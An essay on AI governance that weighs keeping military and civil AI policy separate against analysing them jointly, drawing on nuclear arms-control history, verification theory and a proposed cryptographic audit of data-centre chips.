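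The laws of war cover only part of what armies do with AI. They mostly govern fighting, so they contain little about a model that advises a president before any fighting. Even in battle, a commander can't estimate the harm to civilians without knowing how often the targeting software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Measuring that error is much like measuring how often a self-driving car overlooks a pedestrian, so armies with their own law can still need the methods and evidence of civil testers.

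### Military secrecy would slow civil talks

Delegates to talks on civil AI can discuss test results fairly freely. If those talks also covered targeting software, each government would have to check every document for secrets, and might send fewer engineers and more intelligence officers.

Nuclear history supports this worry. In research that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage deliberation inside governments and the trust they need to cooperate. Excessive secrecy also contributed to the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under one international authority. Other causes were the beginning of the Cold War and the Soviet Union's view that the plan was an attempt to preserve American dominance.

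Keeping the talks apart doesn't remove secrecy from civil AI, however, because companies also protect their models from competitors. The risk a government takes by sharing evidence also depends on how detailed the evidence is. Hatz describes a study of nuclear safety cooperation in which Ding found that sharing more complex technologies required more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Similarly, a demonstration of how a model analyses missile launches could reveal far more than a warning that it sometimes invents sources. A government therefore has good reason to keep classified details out of an international forum, but secrecy is a poor reason to withhold every military failure from its own civil regulator.

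### The cost of treating AI as a security matter

A merged policy could also change who wins arguments about civil AI. Anyone who proposes a safety rule already has to answer the objection that it will help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this objection, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. As in the race models, each country then removes safeguards because its rivals might. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Its supporters had warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

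Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and rejects all of them.

| Assumption | Abiri's objection |
|---|---|
| Deregulation can produce a lasting lead | The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months |
| Regulation slows innovation | Clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors |
| Moving faster without safeguards makes a country safer | It increases the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term and uncontrolled AGI in the long term |

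The objection to the first assumption is weaker for military purposes than it looks. The figures date from early 2025 and measure general performance. Tests of Kimi K3 in 2026 showed that models can differ little in general performance but greatly in hacking ability. On the second assumption, Abiri acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. A car maker can plan for an emissions standard years ahead, but an AI developer may release several models in one year.

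Delay also does more harm when a lead is short. A rule that holds up US models by one month would use up a third of a three-month lead, but only a twelfth of a twelve-month lead. Abiri replies that a lead of a few months isn't worth a permanent loss of oversight. That is convincing if the advantage ends when the rival catches up, but not if three months are enough to gain overwhelming power.

Abiri's objection to the third assumption is the strongest. A country that stops screening orders for dangerous DNA is more exposed to terrorists, no matter how far ahead of China it is.

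However, this objection also counts against completely separating military and civil policy. Abiri defends civil rules because of their effect on national security, and a regulator who left security entirely to the defence ministry couldn't make that case. Separation doesn't prevent the Regulation Sacrifice either. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)), even though the military agreement was separate from any civil rules.

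The greater danger is giving security officials power over civil products. The American export order of June 2026, for instance, cut off hospitals, banks and every other customer from two commercial models.

### When can inspectors tell military from civil use?

A treaty that limits only military technology works best if its members can tell which technology is military. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe have a theory of when members can tell. An arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn how to defeat the country they are visiting. In their theory, how hard this is depends on two features of the technology.

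The first reason is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

The second is integration, which is high when a technology has many uses in the armed forces and the economy and is cheap enough to spread. When integration is high, inspectors checking one use may learn about many others. For example, a visit to a drone factory could reveal trade secrets about batteries and how many drones the country could build in a war.

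| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to agreement: long-range missiles since the 1970s | Inspections are risky but less necessary: warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Inspections must be close, but reveal little else: nuclear plants | "Dead zone", where inspections are necessary but too revealing: cyber weapons, drones |

A change in technology can make agreement easier, as it did with long-range missiles. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States wanted to inspect both before agreeing to freeze missile numbers, but Moscow refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch pads. The superpowers could then limit missiles without inspections.

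Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In the talks, the Soviets wanted to ban the Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because a visit reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. By contrast, spies can see a warship's guns and armour in the shipyard, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspections.

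Vaynman and Volpe placed five of the 24 technologies they examined in the dead zone. Only one of these, biotechnology, led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Five is a small sample, and classifying a technology takes judgement. Politics also mattered, since relations between the superpowers worsened during the first anti-satellite talks. The theory is better at identifying the obstacles negotiators will face than at predicting whether they will succeed.

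### Where AI falls on both scales

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The same model can write software for a bank and plan an air strike, and converting it may take only new instructions. Its military purpose may be visible only in its code or in what people ask it to do. Inspectors who could see those might also learn about other weapons or commercial products. For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. A ban on launching attacks without human approval is one such limit. But other states may discover a violation only after the attack, which would be too late for a nuclear launch.

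The dead zone may not include everything that AI needs. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could focus on the five to ten companies with data centres big enough to train the most advanced models. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each internationally controlled good with both nuclear and other uses.

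Belfield describes a check that would reveal very little about the work in a data centre. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor doesn't see what it is computing. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips idle and secretly uses 1,000 of them. If the auditor tests 50 chips, the chance of missing all the busy ones is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If only 100 chips are busy, that chance rises to about 60 per cent, so the auditor would have to test many more.

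This method could reduce the risk to secrets, but it wouldn't make military AI easier to distinguish from civil AI. The auditor would know that a chip was busy, but not whether it was training a chatbot or a model for the army. Governments could use the check to enforce a limit on all large training runs, but not one on military runs alone. If they want inspections of this kind, they will probably have to include civil data centres, which is a strong practical argument against completely separate policies.

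The check also can't find chips that a government has hidden, or stop an army from using a finished model on a small number of chips. Belfield acknowledges that the approach would lose much of its value if better algorithms let developers train advanced models with far less compute.

### Joint analysis without joint governance

Joint analysis means assessing the effects of military and civil AI together, while joint governance means making rules for both in the same forum. A government can do joint analysis without joint governance, and most of the arguments for separation concern joint governance.

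Nuclear policy is a partial precedent for keeping the two apart. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons, but lets them run civil plants if international inspectors can check that no material goes into bombs. Civil and military activities therefore have different rules, but evidence from civil plants helps to enforce the weapons ban. AI would be harder to manage this way because inspectors can't weigh or count it as they do uranium.

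Godek and Elmgren propose a similar division for talks between Washington and Beijing in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. One coordinating group would oversee subgroups on military and non-military AI, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The two governments would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set procedures for reporting incidents and review incidents afterwards. Agreeing on definitions would take some work, since Washington wrote "Super Intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI" when they announced their September agreement (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

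### What joint analysis needs in practice

Within one country, ministries could begin with a few indicators that are useful on both sides.

| Indicator | Use in civil policy | Use in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a simulated network attack that a model completes | Deciding which safeguards to require before release | Deciding how urgently to strengthen military networks |
| Months until an open-weight model matches the best closed one | Estimating how long limits on access will work | Estimating how long a technical lead will last |
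| How often a model changes its answer to the same question | Deciding whether a hospital can rely on it | Deciding whether it can advise commanders |

The ministries should also agree in advance on the level at which each must act. Otherwise they may keep collecting the numbers without changing any policy.

Secrecy makes it harder to exchange evidence, but an incident report can leave out the target, place and purpose of an operation. It could name the model version and describe what went wrong, how often, and under what conditions. A report that the model invented a source in 3 of 200 summaries would help a hospital regulator and reveal very little about a war. If even that was too sensitive, security-cleared staff at the civil regulator could read the full report and warn the developer. The regulator could in turn tell the defence ministry about new ways to get round a model's safeguards.

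Finally, governments should check how each major civil AI policy affects military matters, and vice versa. Before tightening chip controls, a trade ministry would have to say whether the rival might stop answering the AI hotline. Before blacklisting a supplier, a defence ministry would have to say which civil agencies might lose its products. A civil regulator requiring two months of testing would have to say whether the army would receive urgent updates late. Each would also say what evidence would show its forecast was wrong, and look for it a year later. Doing this for every small purchase would waste time, so governments should reserve it for decisions such as export controls, large military contracts and rules on releasing advanced models.

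Abiri's argument suggests that defence ministries could use the check to block civil rules. To prevent this, the group running the check should have no power to change or suspend a rule, and the civil regulator should make the final decision on civil products. Even then, the regulator might give way to a secret warning it could not challenge. Such warnings would be easier to dispute if a few independent experts with security clearance could examine the evidence behind them.
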